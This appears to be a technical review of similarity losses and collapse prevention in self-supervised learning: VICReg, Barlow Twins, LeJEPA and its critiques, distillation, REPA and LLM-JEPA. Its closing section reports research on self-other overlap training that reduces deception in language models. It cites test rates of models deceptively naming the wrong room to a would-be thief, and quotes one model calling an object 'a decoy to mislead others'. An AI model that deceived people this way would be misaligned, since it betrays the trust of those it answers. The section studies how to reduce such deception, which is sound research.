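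Siméoni and colleagues repair damaged patch embeddings with a method called Gram anchoring, which uses cosine similarity to compare patches within an image. They compute the cosine between every pair of patches, once with the student and once with an earlier copy of the teacher, and penalize the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. The penalty keeps the similarities close to the earlier ones but still lets the embeddings move, since rotating them all together changes no cosine. Gram anchoring improved the outlining of objects within 10,000 steps, even when training had already damaged the patch embeddings badly. The earlier copy has to come from before the damage. Copies from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, while one from a million steps made the results worse.

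*HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the same repair with a teacher from step 200,000. But *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the repair's effects depend on the size of the model and on which earlier network serves as the teacher. In a medium-sized model, one version of the repair made corresponding patches much easier to match, but had mixed effects on how well the patches recorded appearance. In a larger model, it improved how well patches in the deep layers recorded appearance, but did not consistently improve matching.

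## Penalties that keep embeddings spread out

A third remedy adds a loss term that penalizes the encoder when its embeddings vary too little within a batch. A collapsed encoder then has a high loss, as it does under a contrastive loss, but the method doesn't use individual inputs as negatives. It also needs no predictor, stop-gradient or moving-average target. Most methods of this kind compare positive pairs by squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine.

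### VICReg

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) combines three loss terms. Let Z hold the embeddings of one view of each image in a batch, and Z′ those of the other view. Each embedding has d coordinates.

invariance: s = average of ‖z − z′‖² over the positive pairs

variance: v(Z) = average over coordinates of max(0, 1 − √(Var + ε))

covariance: c(Z) = (1/d) × sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates

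loss = 25 s + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′)

Var is the variance of a coordinate across the batch, and ε = 0.0001 keeps the square root numerically stable near zero. In a collapsed batch every variance is 0, so the square root is 0.01 and v is 0.99. The other terms are 0, so the total loss is 25 × (0.99 + 0.99) = 49.5. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1, v is 0.

The variance term uses the standard deviation because the variance itself gives almost no gradient near collapse. For example, if a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and an embedding lies one standard deviation from the mean, the gradient pushing that embedding outwards has a magnitude of 0.71, up to a constant factor. With the variance, it would be 0.02.

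When all embeddings are exactly equal, VICReg's penalty is strictly positive but its gradient is zero. This collapsed state is still unstable, as it is with InfoNCE, because any small difference between embeddings starts to grow. Giakoumoglou and colleagues write that explicit penalties have a strictly positive gradient at collapse, which is incorrect for VICReg.

The covariance term, c, stops coordinates from duplicating one another. If all d coordinates were identical and had a standard deviation of 1, the variance term, v, would be 0, but c would be d − 1. Bardes and colleagues trained versions with different weights on the loss terms for 100 epochs on ImageNet.

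| Weights of invariance, variance and covariance | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | Collapsed |
| 25, 0, 1 | Collapsed |
| 1, 1, 0 | 57.5% |
| 1, 1, 1 | Collapsed |
| 5, 5, 1 | 68.1% |
| 25, 25, 1 | 68.6% |

The collapse at equal weights shows that including a variance penalty isn't enough. The embeddings had 8,192 coordinates and the batches 2,048 images, so chance correlations alone make c about 4 even if the coordinates are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Complete collapse adds only 0.99 to v. At equal weights, the encoder can therefore lower its loss by shrinking the embeddings. This explains only part of the failure, because by this calculation the loss is lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.4, not zero.

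VICReg applies its loss to the output of an expander, which users discard after training, as they do with SimCLR's projection head. Accuracy rose from 55.9% with a 256-dimensional expander to 68.6% with 8,192 dimensions. After 1,000 epochs, VICReg reached 73.2%, between SimCLR and BYOL.

The penalties can also replace the predictor and batch normalization that SimSiam depends on. With both removed, SimSiam collapsed, but it reached 56.8% with the variance penalty and 66.1% with both penalties. VICReg applies its penalties to each branch separately, so the two encoders can have different designs. When Bardes and colleagues used it to train an image encoder and a text encoder together, the right caption ranked first for 33.6% of images, compared with 30.3% with a contrastive loss.

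### Barlow Twins

The covariance term comes from a slightly older method. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across the batch, between coordinate i in one view and coordinate j in the other. Their loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.005 × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Barlow Twins computes a table of correlations between the embedding coordinates of two views of the same images. It trains this table towards ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each coordinate agrees between the two views and is uncorrelated with all the others. Correlation is the cosine similarity of two centred lists, so Barlow Twins uses cosine, but each list holds one coordinate's values across images instead of one image's embedding.

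In a collapsed batch every coordinate is constant, so its correlation is 0/0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the correlation 0. The loss is then d, which is 8,192 for Zbontar and colleagues' embeddings.

Barlow Twins reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs. With only the diagonal term of its loss, it reached 57.3%, close to VICReg's accuracy without the covariance term. The embeddings didn't collapse, because a coordinate has to vary to have a correlation of 1. With only the off-diagonal term, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level.

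### Why the distance is usually Euclidean

The variance penalty fixes the scale of the embeddings, so a network can't reduce the squared Euclidean distance between them by shrinking them. The distance measure therefore no longer has to ignore length, as cosine distance does.

Cosine distance works badly with a variance penalty on the raw embeddings. An encoder that multiplies a fixed vector by an image's brightness has a cosine loss of 0, yet each of its coordinates can vary as much as the variance term requires. Only a covariance term would penalize this encoder. If squared Euclidean distance replaced cosine distance, the loss would also penalize any difference in brightness between the two views.

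If the embeddings are scaled to length one before the penalty is applied, their d coordinates can't all have a standard deviation above 1/√d, so they can't all reach a target of 1. When Bardes and colleagues scaled the embeddings this way and used a target of 1/√d instead, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 65.1%. The squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors is twice their cosine distance, so this in effect tested VICReg with cosine distance.

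The test may have put cosine at a disadvantage. With 8,192 dimensions, the target is 0.011, but ε alone gives a collapsed coordinate a value of 0.010. Bardes and colleagues mention no change to ε. If they left it at 0.0001, complete collapse would have raised v by only 0.001, so the penalty would have done little to prevent it. Zbontar and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 71.4% to 69.8%, when they put Barlow Twins embeddings on the unit sphere.

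### LeJEPA

VICReg constrains only the variances and covariances of the embeddings, while Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, constrain their whole distribution. They conclude that the best distribution when nobody knows what tasks the embeddings will be used for is the isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero with the same variance in every direction.

One argument for spreading embeddings out evenly considers linear models trained on them. Suppose two sets of embeddings contain the same information and have the same total variance, but only one spreads that variance evenly over all directions. If the linear model has a penalty on its weights, there is always some task on which the uneven set gives a larger systematic error. Without such a penalty, the uneven set makes the fitted weights less certain. In two dimensions, for example, variances of 1.8 and 0.2 instead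 of 1 and 1 make the total variance of the fitted weights 2.8 times as large.

That second result matters less than it seems to, because least squares without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change to its inputs. The uncertainty in the weights therefore doesn't make the predictions worse.

The linear argument gives a reason for equal variances but not for a Gaussian shape. To justify that shape, Balestriero and LeCun analyse methods that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby embeddings. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimizes the main term of the average squared bias.

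#### Testing one direction at a time

Comparing distributions in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so LeJEPA compares one-dimensional projections. This is sound in principle because a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when every one-dimensional projection of it is a standard normal, as *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) explains. The penalty, called SIGReg, works as follows:

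1. Draw random unit vectors, typically 1,024 of them, and replace them at every training step.
2. For each unit vector a, compute the dot product a·z for every embedding z in the batch.
3. Measure how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution.
4. Average the results over all the unit vectors.

For step 3, Balestriero and LeCun use the Epps–Pulley test:

T = n ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) = average of exp(i t a·z)

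Here n is the batch size, i is the square root of −1, and w(t) is a weight that shrinks for large t. The function φ describes the distribution of the projected numbers, and for a standard normal it equals exp(−t²/2). SIGReg easily detects complete collapse. If every embedding is zero, φ(t) is 1 for all t, and with the weight in the published code, T is about 105 for a batch of 256, compared with an average of 1.06 for a Gaussian batch.

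LeJEPA adds SIGReg to the squared Euclidean distance between each view's embedding and the average embedding of the image's larger crops. The recommended weights are 0.05 for SIGReg and 0.95 for the distance.

SIGReg can detect patterns that VICReg misses. Suppose the first coordinate x is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the second is x or −x with equal probability, so the points lie on two crossing lines. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0, so VICReg's penalties are 0. But half the points project to exactly zero on the diagonal, which would not happen with a normal distribution.

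If embeddings reached the isotropic target, cosine would suit them well. Cosines between unrelated inputs would be distributed like cosines between random directions. In 256 dimensions, embedding lengths would vary by only about 4% around 16, so cosine and Euclidean distance would rank neighbours almost identically.

#### The reported experiments

Balestriero and LeCun tested LeJEPA on more than 10 datasets and more than 60 network designs. About 50 of these, from eight families, reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training remained stable in a network with 1.8 billion parameters, and a large image transformer, ViT-H/14, reached 79% on the full ImageNet. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with accuracy, so users can compare training runs without labels.

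In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) report that LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points with the weight on SIGReg, although the method has been described as stable across settings.

### What SIGReg fails to detect

Das and Chaudhari argue that SIGReg is too weak to enforce its target. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to a subspace of a 64-dimensional space and minimized SIGReg by gradient descent. They then used SIGReg as a statistical test, with a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of truly Gaussian batches. The test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32.

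SIGReg needs a large enough batch to detect that embeddings fill only r of their d dimensions. If such embeddings keep the same total variance, the variance of their projections is above 1 in some directions and below 1 in others, with a standard deviation of √(2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))) across random directions. But the measured variance of a batch of n standard Gaussian embeddings also differs from 1 by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). SIGReg can detect the missing dimensions only if the first standard deviation clearly exceeds the second.

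| Dimensions filled | Batch size | Spread due to missing dimensions | Spread due to chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 of 64 | 256 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 32 of 64 | 256 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 64 of 256 | 256 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 48 of 64 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Adding projections doesn't change either figure, but larger batches help. With 1,024 embeddings per batch, SIGReg correctly rejected the batches confined to 48 dimensions.

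SIGReg is stronger in training than the 90% figure suggests, because gradient descent adjusted those particular batches to pass, and an encoder can't rearrange its embeddings for each random batch. Das and Chaudhari derive a formula by which ordinary random batches from a 32-dimensional Gaussian would score about 2 on average, nearly twice the 1.06 of a full Gaussian. That difference would affect training over many steps.

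Measurements on a trained encoder are therefore better evidence. Das and Chaudhari use the participation ratio to estimate how many directions the embeddings fill. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. For an encoder trained with SIGReg on 64-dimensional embeddings of small photographs, the ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. They computed it from 10,000 images, so sampling error can't explain much of the gap between these values and the maximum of 64.

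### Whether the target is right

Das and Chaudhari also argue that embeddings shouldn't be isotropic Gaussian. The proof in *LeJEPA* concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, and real tasks are not arbitrary. *UR-JEPA* (2026) raises the related objection that SIGReg pushes embeddings to fill every dimension even if the data vary in only a few ways.

LeJEPA's two terms also conflict. One pushes the embeddings toward an isotropic Gaussian, in which length is independent of direction. The other pulls together the embeddings of each image's views. If those embeddings all have length ρ, this term is proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much their directions disagree. Suppose one image has D = 0.1, another has D = 0.5, and the available lengths are 7 and 9. The sum of ρ²D is 81 × 0.1 + 49 × 0.5 = 32.6 if the second image gets the shorter length, and 45.4 if the first does. The term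 is therefore lower when images whose views disagree have shorter embeddings. Those are often ambiguous images that lie between two classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

The trained encoders showed this pattern with both SIGReg and the replacement that Das and Chaudhari propose. The length of an embedding is informative, as it is in encoders trained on cosine losses. With the replacement, a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.7% on all images and 91.8% on the tenth of images with the longest embeddings.

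#### PolarReg

Their replacement, PolarReg, constrains length and direction separately and allows them to depend on each other. It uses cosine similarity for the directions:

- It sorts the lengths of all embeddings in the batch and compares them with the lengths expected from an isotropic Gaussian, which lie close to √d.
- It averages the views of each image, computes the cosine between every pair of images, sorts these cosines, and compares them with those expected from random directions.

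In both cases the penalty is the average squared difference between the sorted values and the expected ones. Missing dimensions are much easier to detect from the cosines than with SIGReg. For 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the embeddings fill only 48 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.0170, however they are arranged.

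On ImageNet-100, the first version of PolarReg reached 81.00% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 78.92% for SIGReg. Adding a penalty that made length and direction more independent lowered PolarReg's accuracy to 79.98%, which is direct evidence against the full Gaussian target, at least on this dataset.

The final version reached 82.42%. It calculates a slightly better-spread target position for each embedding and pulls the embedding towards it, with a stop-gradient on the target, instead of adding the penalties to the loss. This keeps the strength of the correction steady, so Das and Chaudhari could use the same settings in all their experiments.

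On the full ImageNet, they compared PolarReg with LeJEPA and with VISReg, a variant that Balestriero co-authored.

| Method | Epochs | ViT-B (smaller network) | ViT-L (larger network) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeJEPA | 100 | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| VISReg | 100 | Not reported | 75.6% |
| VISReg | 400 | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | 100 | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| PolarReg | 400 | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| DINO | 400 | 78.2% | Not reported |
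| iBOT | 400 | 79.8% | Not reported |

With the larger network, PolarReg needed 86 epochs to match what VISReg reached in 400, or 4.7 times fewer. The comparison does not include a 400-epoch run of LeJEPA. With the smaller network, DINO and iBOT, which use moving-average targets, still did better than PolarReg, so an explicit penalty, though it simplifies training, does not necessarily make the model more accurate.

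Das and Chaudhari cite LocaLeJEPA, a 2026 method that Balestriero co-authored, which replaces the isotropic Gaussian target when something is known about the geometry of the data.

### Does a fuller rank mean better features?

Researchers often judge these penalties by effective rank, another estimate of how many directions the embeddings fill. *Drive vs. Decay* computes it from the singular values σᵢ of the table of embeddings, which measure how far the embeddings extend in each direction:

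effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, which drops to 2 if two of them fall to zero. Singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.56. For centred embeddings with those same singular values, the participation ratio is only 1.12, because it squares the singular values first and so gives the largest one more weight. Values of the two measures therefore can't be compared directly.

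*Drive vs. Decay* tested both SIGReg and its near-identity predictor on I-JEPA, in short ImageNet runs of 30 epochs.

| Version | Effective rank | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I-JEPA | 107.2 | 25.22% |
| With SIGReg | 185.6 | 29.19% |
| With the near-identity predictor | 188.5 | 31.69% |
| With both | 206.7 | 32.23% |

SIGReg raised both effective rank and accuracy. But the near-identity predictor gave almost the same rank and 2.5 points more accuracy, so rank can't account for all of the gain in accuracy. *Drive vs. Decay* concludes that on images, effective rank is "necessary for accuracy without being sufficient".

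A high rank isn't enough to make embeddings useful. An encoder that assigned each image a random vector would fill every dimension and satisfy SIGReg, but its embeddings would not reflect what the images have in common. In small experiments by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, removing the term that makes views of an image agree lowered accuracy by 13.4 points, the largest drop in their tests, even though the penalty against collapse remained.

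The value of well-spread embeddings also depends on the task. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, trained seven self-supervised methods on time series. LeJEPA often collapsed with the usual ways of altering the data, so they designed a different one for it. With the encoder frozen, LeJEPA then had the highest accuracy on five of nine classification datasets. At forecasting, it did worse than an encoder with random weights on every dataset, with up to about twice the error.

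## Cosine losses with a fixed target or a second task

A network trained to match fixed vectors can't reach the lowest possible loss with a constant output unless all the vectors point the same way. Training can change only one vector of each pair, which removes one of the premises behind complete collapse. A constant output can still give a low loss if the targets point in similar directions. Other methods let training change both vectors and rely on a second task, such as predicting the next word, to prevent collapse.

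### What a constant answer can score

Suppose a frozen network, the teacher, gives each input a target vector of length one, and another network, the student, learns to output vectors with the same directions. If the student instead gives every input the same unit vector c, its average cosine similarity to the targets is c·m, where m is the mean of the targets. The best choice of c points along m and scores ‖m‖. In a large set, the squared length of m is also the mean cosine of random pairs of targets, so

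best constant score = √(mean pairwise cosine of the targets)

If the targets have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.9, a student that gives the same output for every input can reach an average cosine of about 0.95 with them, even though its output carries no information about the input. Highly anisotropic encoders produce such targets. The table applies the formula to the random-pair averages given earlier for five text encoders.

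| Teacher | Mean pairwise cosine | Best constant score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.62 |
| E5-large | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.98 |

A perfect student has a cosine similarity of 1 with its targets, so the constant solution isn't a minimum, and training doesn't usually get stuck there. Different targets give gradients that move the output in different directions, and these gradients cancel only for weights that change every output in the same way. If the student's earlier layers still respond to a feature that helps predict the target, the gradient for that feature's weights isn't zero.

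Squared error offers the same protection. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, note that a constant prediction's squared error is at least the variance of the targets. For unit targets with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.9, that variance is 0.1.

### Centring the targets

A student whose output is constant can get nearly the same raw cosine score as one that has learned a good deal. Suppose each target has a shared part with squared length 0.9 and, at right angles to it, an individual part with squared length 0.1. Student A always outputs the shared direction. Student B mixes the two parts in the right proportions, but its individual part has a cosine of only 0.5 with the correct one. Both students have a cosine of about 0.95 with the target.

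| | Raw cosine | Cosine after centring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 0.95 | None (every output becomes zero) |
| Student B | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Perfect student | 1 | 1 |

Centring here means subtracting the mean target from the targets and each student's mean output from its outputs. In practice, subtracting the mean from a nearly constant student's outputs leaves a little noise, which has a cosine of about 0 with the targets.

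Centring the targets before training also helps. With the raw targets in this example, a perfect student scores only 0.05 higher than a constant one, which is a small part of any loss that includes other terms. With centred targets, the best constant student scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A student can still score well by matching only a few large coordinates, but standardizing each coordinate would correct this.

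### Distilling a large model into a small one

Distillation trains a small student network to imitate a large teacher network, so that users can run a model that needs less compute. The student can be trained to match the teacher's final outputs or, in feature distillation, its internal vectors. The two networks' vectors often have different numbers of coordinates, so *DAC-Loop* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, adds a trainable projection that maps the student's vectors into the teacher's space.

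Whether the projection is applied to the student's or the teacher's vectors affects both collapse and quality. Projecting the student's vectors leaves the targets fixed. If a trainable projection compresses the teacher's vectors instead, a cosine loss alone could make it map them all to one direction, and the student would only have to output that direction for every input.

*Preserving Angles Improves Feature Distillation of Foundation Models* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) compresses the teacher's vectors and avoids this problem. Its method, CosPress, trains the projection that compresses them on a separate loss, which preserves the cosines between images. For each image, a softmax turns its similarities to the other images into probabilities, and the loss compares these probabilities before and after compression. The student then minimizes its cosine distance to the compressed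 vectors, and the gradient of this second loss doesn't reach the projection. When Mannix and colleagues let the gradient reach the projection but gave the first loss 10 or 100 times the weight of the second, accuracy hardly changed, so preserving the cosines was enough to keep the compressed vectors apart.

The table compares CosPress with Proteus, which uses squared error and puts the projection on the student's side. The teacher was a small version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and the student was even smaller. In the last row, 50 is chance, and 100 means the method always ranks images unlike the training data as more unusual than images similar to it.

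| | Proteus | CosPress | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy, nearest neighbours | 73.1% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 76.1% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| Detecting very unfamiliar images | 74.2 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

Most of this advantage probably doesn't come from cosine. When Mannix and colleagues replaced cosine distance with squared error in CosPress and left the rest unchanged, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 74.2%. That test measured classification, so it doesn't show how much cosine helps with unfamiliar images. The position of the projection seems to matter more. Users discard Proteus's projection after training, but its output classified images more accurately than the student's own vectors did (73.5% against 73.1%), so the projection had learned some of what the student was supposed to learn.

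*LM-SPT* (2025), a study of speech models, gives a theoretical argument for squared error. Cosine distance does not constrain the length of the student's vectors, so their distribution matches the teacher's less closely whenever the lengths differ. This matters if later layers use the length, but not if users compare the vectors only by cosine. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) adds half the cosine distance between averaged features to the squared error.

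CosPress has no second task to correct the student where the distillation images give it too little to learn from. A larger CosPress student, trained on ImageNet, scored 63.4% on a test of aircraft types. DINOv2's own model of that size scored 74.0%, although the two models' averages over nine datasets were within a point of each other. Mannix and colleagues point out that ImageNet has a single airliner class with about 1,300 images, while DINOv2's training data included about a million images similar to the aircraft set.

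### Representation alignment in image generators

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, it receives an image with added noise and learns to predict how to remove it. This also teaches it something about what images show, but less than encoders such as DINOv2 learn. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, introduced REPA, which adds a cosine term to the usual loss:

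loss = denoising loss − λ × average over patches of cos(yₙ, h(zₙ))

Here yₙ is the frozen encoder's vector for patch n of the clean image, zₙ is the generator's hidden vector for the same patch of the noisy image, and h is a small trainable network. The generator therefore has to predict from the noisy patch what the encoder extracts from the clean one.

Yu and colleagues measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Their largest model, SiT-XL/2, scored 17.2 after 400,000 training steps without REPA and 7.9 with it. Without REPA, it needed 7 million steps, 17.5 times as many, to reach 8.3. REPA kept its advantage with longer training, reaching 5.9 after 4 million steps. These scores are without classifier-free guidance, a technique that improves images at generation time. With guidance, REPA lowered the best score from 2.06 to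 1.80.

In a smaller model, plain cosine similarity and a form of InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, led to almost the same final FID (9.9 and 10.0), though the contrastive loss helped more early in training. This fits the argument about fixed targets, since the generator doesn't need negatives to prevent collapse when the targets already differ.

More alignment didn't always produce better images. Yu and colleagues attached the alignment term, in its contrastive form, to different layers of a 24-layer generator, and each time trained a linear classifier on that layer's vectors.

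| Aligned layer | Classifier accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not reported | 18.8 |
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

Aligning a deeper layer gave vectors that were better for classification but worse for generation. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need to be free to produce fine detail, which an encoder trained to recognize objects can ignore. The denoising loss guards against a useless constant, but it doesn't fully protect this detail when the alignment term pulls the same layers towards a different target. Still, aligning even the worst layer was much better than no alignment.

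FID also depended on which frozen encoder supplied the target. With alignment at layer 8, it was 12.5 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, and 10.0 for a large DINOv2. Larger versions of DINOv2 brought no clear benefit, perhaps because Meta distilled the smaller ones from the largest.

A high cosine with DINOv2's patch vectors would be weak evidence of success, because a constant output might also score well. Yu and colleagues also measured classifier accuracy and a version of CKA based on nearest neighbours, and REPA improved both.

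### Matching embeddings in language models

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, add a cosine term to next-word prediction. Their method uses pairs that express the same thing in two ways, such as an English description of a text pattern and the regular expression (a piece of code) that matches it:

loss = next-token loss + λ × cosine distance(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

Enc gives the last-layer vector of the final token. The model also acts as the predictor, Pred, by processing up to four special tokens appended to the text. With no special tokens, Pred leaves the embedding unchanged. The text and the code can't attend to each other when the model computes their embeddings, so neither embedding can copy from the other.

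Both embeddings come from the model being trained, so it could minimize the cosine term by giving every input the same embedding. Only the next-token loss discourages this. Huang and colleagues varied the weight of the next-token loss while keeping the cosine term's weight at 1. Dinh and Vo report that accuracy in this experiment was 0% without the next-token loss and rose steadily to about 70% at full weight. The 0% accuracy doesn't prove that the embeddings collapsed, because a model no longer trained to write code could fail for that reason alone.

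#### Which distance worked

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write regular expressions and counted only exact matches as correct. They ran each version five times with λ = 1.

| Added term | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.3% |
| Cosine distance | 71.5% |
| Mean squared error | 70.6% |
| Euclidean distance, not squared | 2.2% |
| InfoNCE, temperature 0.07 | 34.4% |

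Cosine's lead over mean squared error is smaller than the variation between runs. Euclidean distance and InfoNCE may have failed more because of the size of their gradients than because of their geometry. For two perpendicular 2,048-dimensional vectors with coordinates of typical size 1, the gradient with respect to one vector has size 0.02 for cosine distance, 0.06 for mean squared error and 1 for Euclidean distance. A low temperature also scales up InfoNCE's gradient. With the same λ, these two terms could overwhelm the next-token loss, and they might have worked with a smaller λ.

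Gains on other tasks were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 21.6% on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and from 69.4% to 70.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. A Qwen model improved from 44.3% to 45.0% on GSM8K mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning, then used the same rate for their own method while searching 20 combinations of λ and the number of special tokens. That extra search could account for part of the smaller gains, but it could hardly explain the 14-point gain on regular expressions.

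The extra term also doubles the computation needed for training. Applying it to only a quarter of the batches, with four times the weight, gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the full method with the same amount of computation.

#### What next-word prediction leaves unprotected

A last-layer vector is used only to predict the next token. If every answer began with the same bracket, the vector at the end of the question could be the same for all questions without raising the next-token loss. The model would still need to distinguish the questions, but it could do so in earlier layers and at other positions. Good generation therefore doesn't guarantee that the embeddings in the cosine term are informative.

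Huang and colleagues offer evidence of structure in the embeddings. After training with the cosine term, the differences between text and code embeddings had much smaller singular values, and a nearly linear map related the two sets. Complete collapse would also produce both results, so ruling it out requires comparing unrelated pairs.

Dinh and Vo trained a text encoder only to predict the embeddings of hidden words, without next-word prediction. They used stop-gradient and a moving-average target, but the mean cosine similarity between embeddings of different inputs still rose to nearly 1 in all five runs. When they trained an image encoder in a similar way, its embeddings stayed apart.

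They attribute this to ambiguity. The hidden word in "the soup was ___" could be "hot" or "cold", and squared error rewards predicting the average of the two embeddings. Cosine has the same problem. If the two words are equally likely and have perpendicular embeddings, the best single prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The similarity rises to 1 if the encoder gives both words the same embedding, so the loss pushes the encoder to merge them. Next-word prediction avoids this by assigning a probability to each word.

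Later work has tried to make the added term more useful. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) argues that strong alignment doesn't by itself make predictions accurate or stable. It stores earlier training pairs, reuses them for both losses, and reports better results than LLM-JEPA on regular expressions, database queries, mathematics and factual questions. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero) proposes a related term based on the hypothesis that a text's hidden vectors follow a nearly straight path over short stretches.

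### Self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) use a similarity loss to make language models less deceptive. They reason that a model can deceive someone only if it represents that person differently from itself, and they cite studies that link empathy to overlap between the brain's responses to self and to others. Their training prompts come in pairs. In one prompt of each pair, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to him.

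The loss is the mean squared error between the two prompts' activations at the output of one attention layer, not the cosine distance. Training updated only small adapters, which are low-rank additions to the attention weights, and ran for 8 to 15 epochs.

In the main test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room the object is in. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table gives averages over five training runs, each tested on 250 examples. MT-Bench scores general ability out of 10.

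| | Mistral, 7B | Gemma 2, 27B | CalmeRys, 78B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive answers before | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| MT-Bench before and after | 7.26, 7.30 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.50 |
| Bob's viewpoint, correct before and after | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 95.2% |

The effect carried over to some new situations. In a treasure hunt, deceptive answers fell from nearly 100% to 0% for the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% for Mistral. In an escape room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell below 7%.

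These tests can't fully distinguish honesty from a simpler habit of naming the room with the valuable object or the key, whatever the question, because that room is the honest answer in all three situations. One of Mistral's answers after training hints at this habit. It named the right room, then called the plastic fork in the other room "a decoy to mislead others". A test in which Bob asks for the cheap object would help tell the two explanations apart.

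#### Losing the distinction between self and other

A model needs to distinguish itself from others for many tasks, such as working out what someone else knows. The training loss does not protect this ability. Both sets of activations can change, and the loss would be lowest if they were identical for every prompt. The narrow intervention limits the damage in the language-model experiments, which use one layer, small adapters, a few kinds of prompt and a short training run.

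Carauleanu and colleagues tested directly whether the models had lost the distinction between self and other (last row of the table). In the test scenario, the model and Bob have seen the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model has to identify where Bob thinks it is. Two models still made no mistakes, and the largest was wrong in about one case in 20. This is evidence against a complete merging of self and other, but it covers only one simple situation. The largest model also had the biggest fall in deception, so stronger training might weaken the distinction more.

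Carauleanu and colleagues added a second task in a separate experiment with simulated agents that move towards a goal. One agent had learned to lure another into a trap. The new loss brought its activations when the other agent was in view closer to those when the other agent was out of view, and also penalized changes to its movements. The agent then behaved much more like one trained without a reward for deception. The penalty protects the movements it measures, but it also partly preserves the deceptive agent's behaviour, so its weight matters. Carauleanu and colleagues expect to include a similar term in future work on language models.

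Using squared error makes the measured overlap harder to interpret. Across Mistral's feed-forward layers, the error between paired prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.078, but shrinking every activation by 15% would have the same effect without changing the angle between the two representations. Cosine distance would rule out that explanation. However, prompts that share most of their words probably start with a high cosine similarity, so their distance would need to be compared with that of unrelated prompts. For Gemma, the same squared-error measurement didn't change. The researchers then looked at the attention layers and found a fall from 11 to 7.67, which is weaker evidence because they chose that measure after the first one showed no change.
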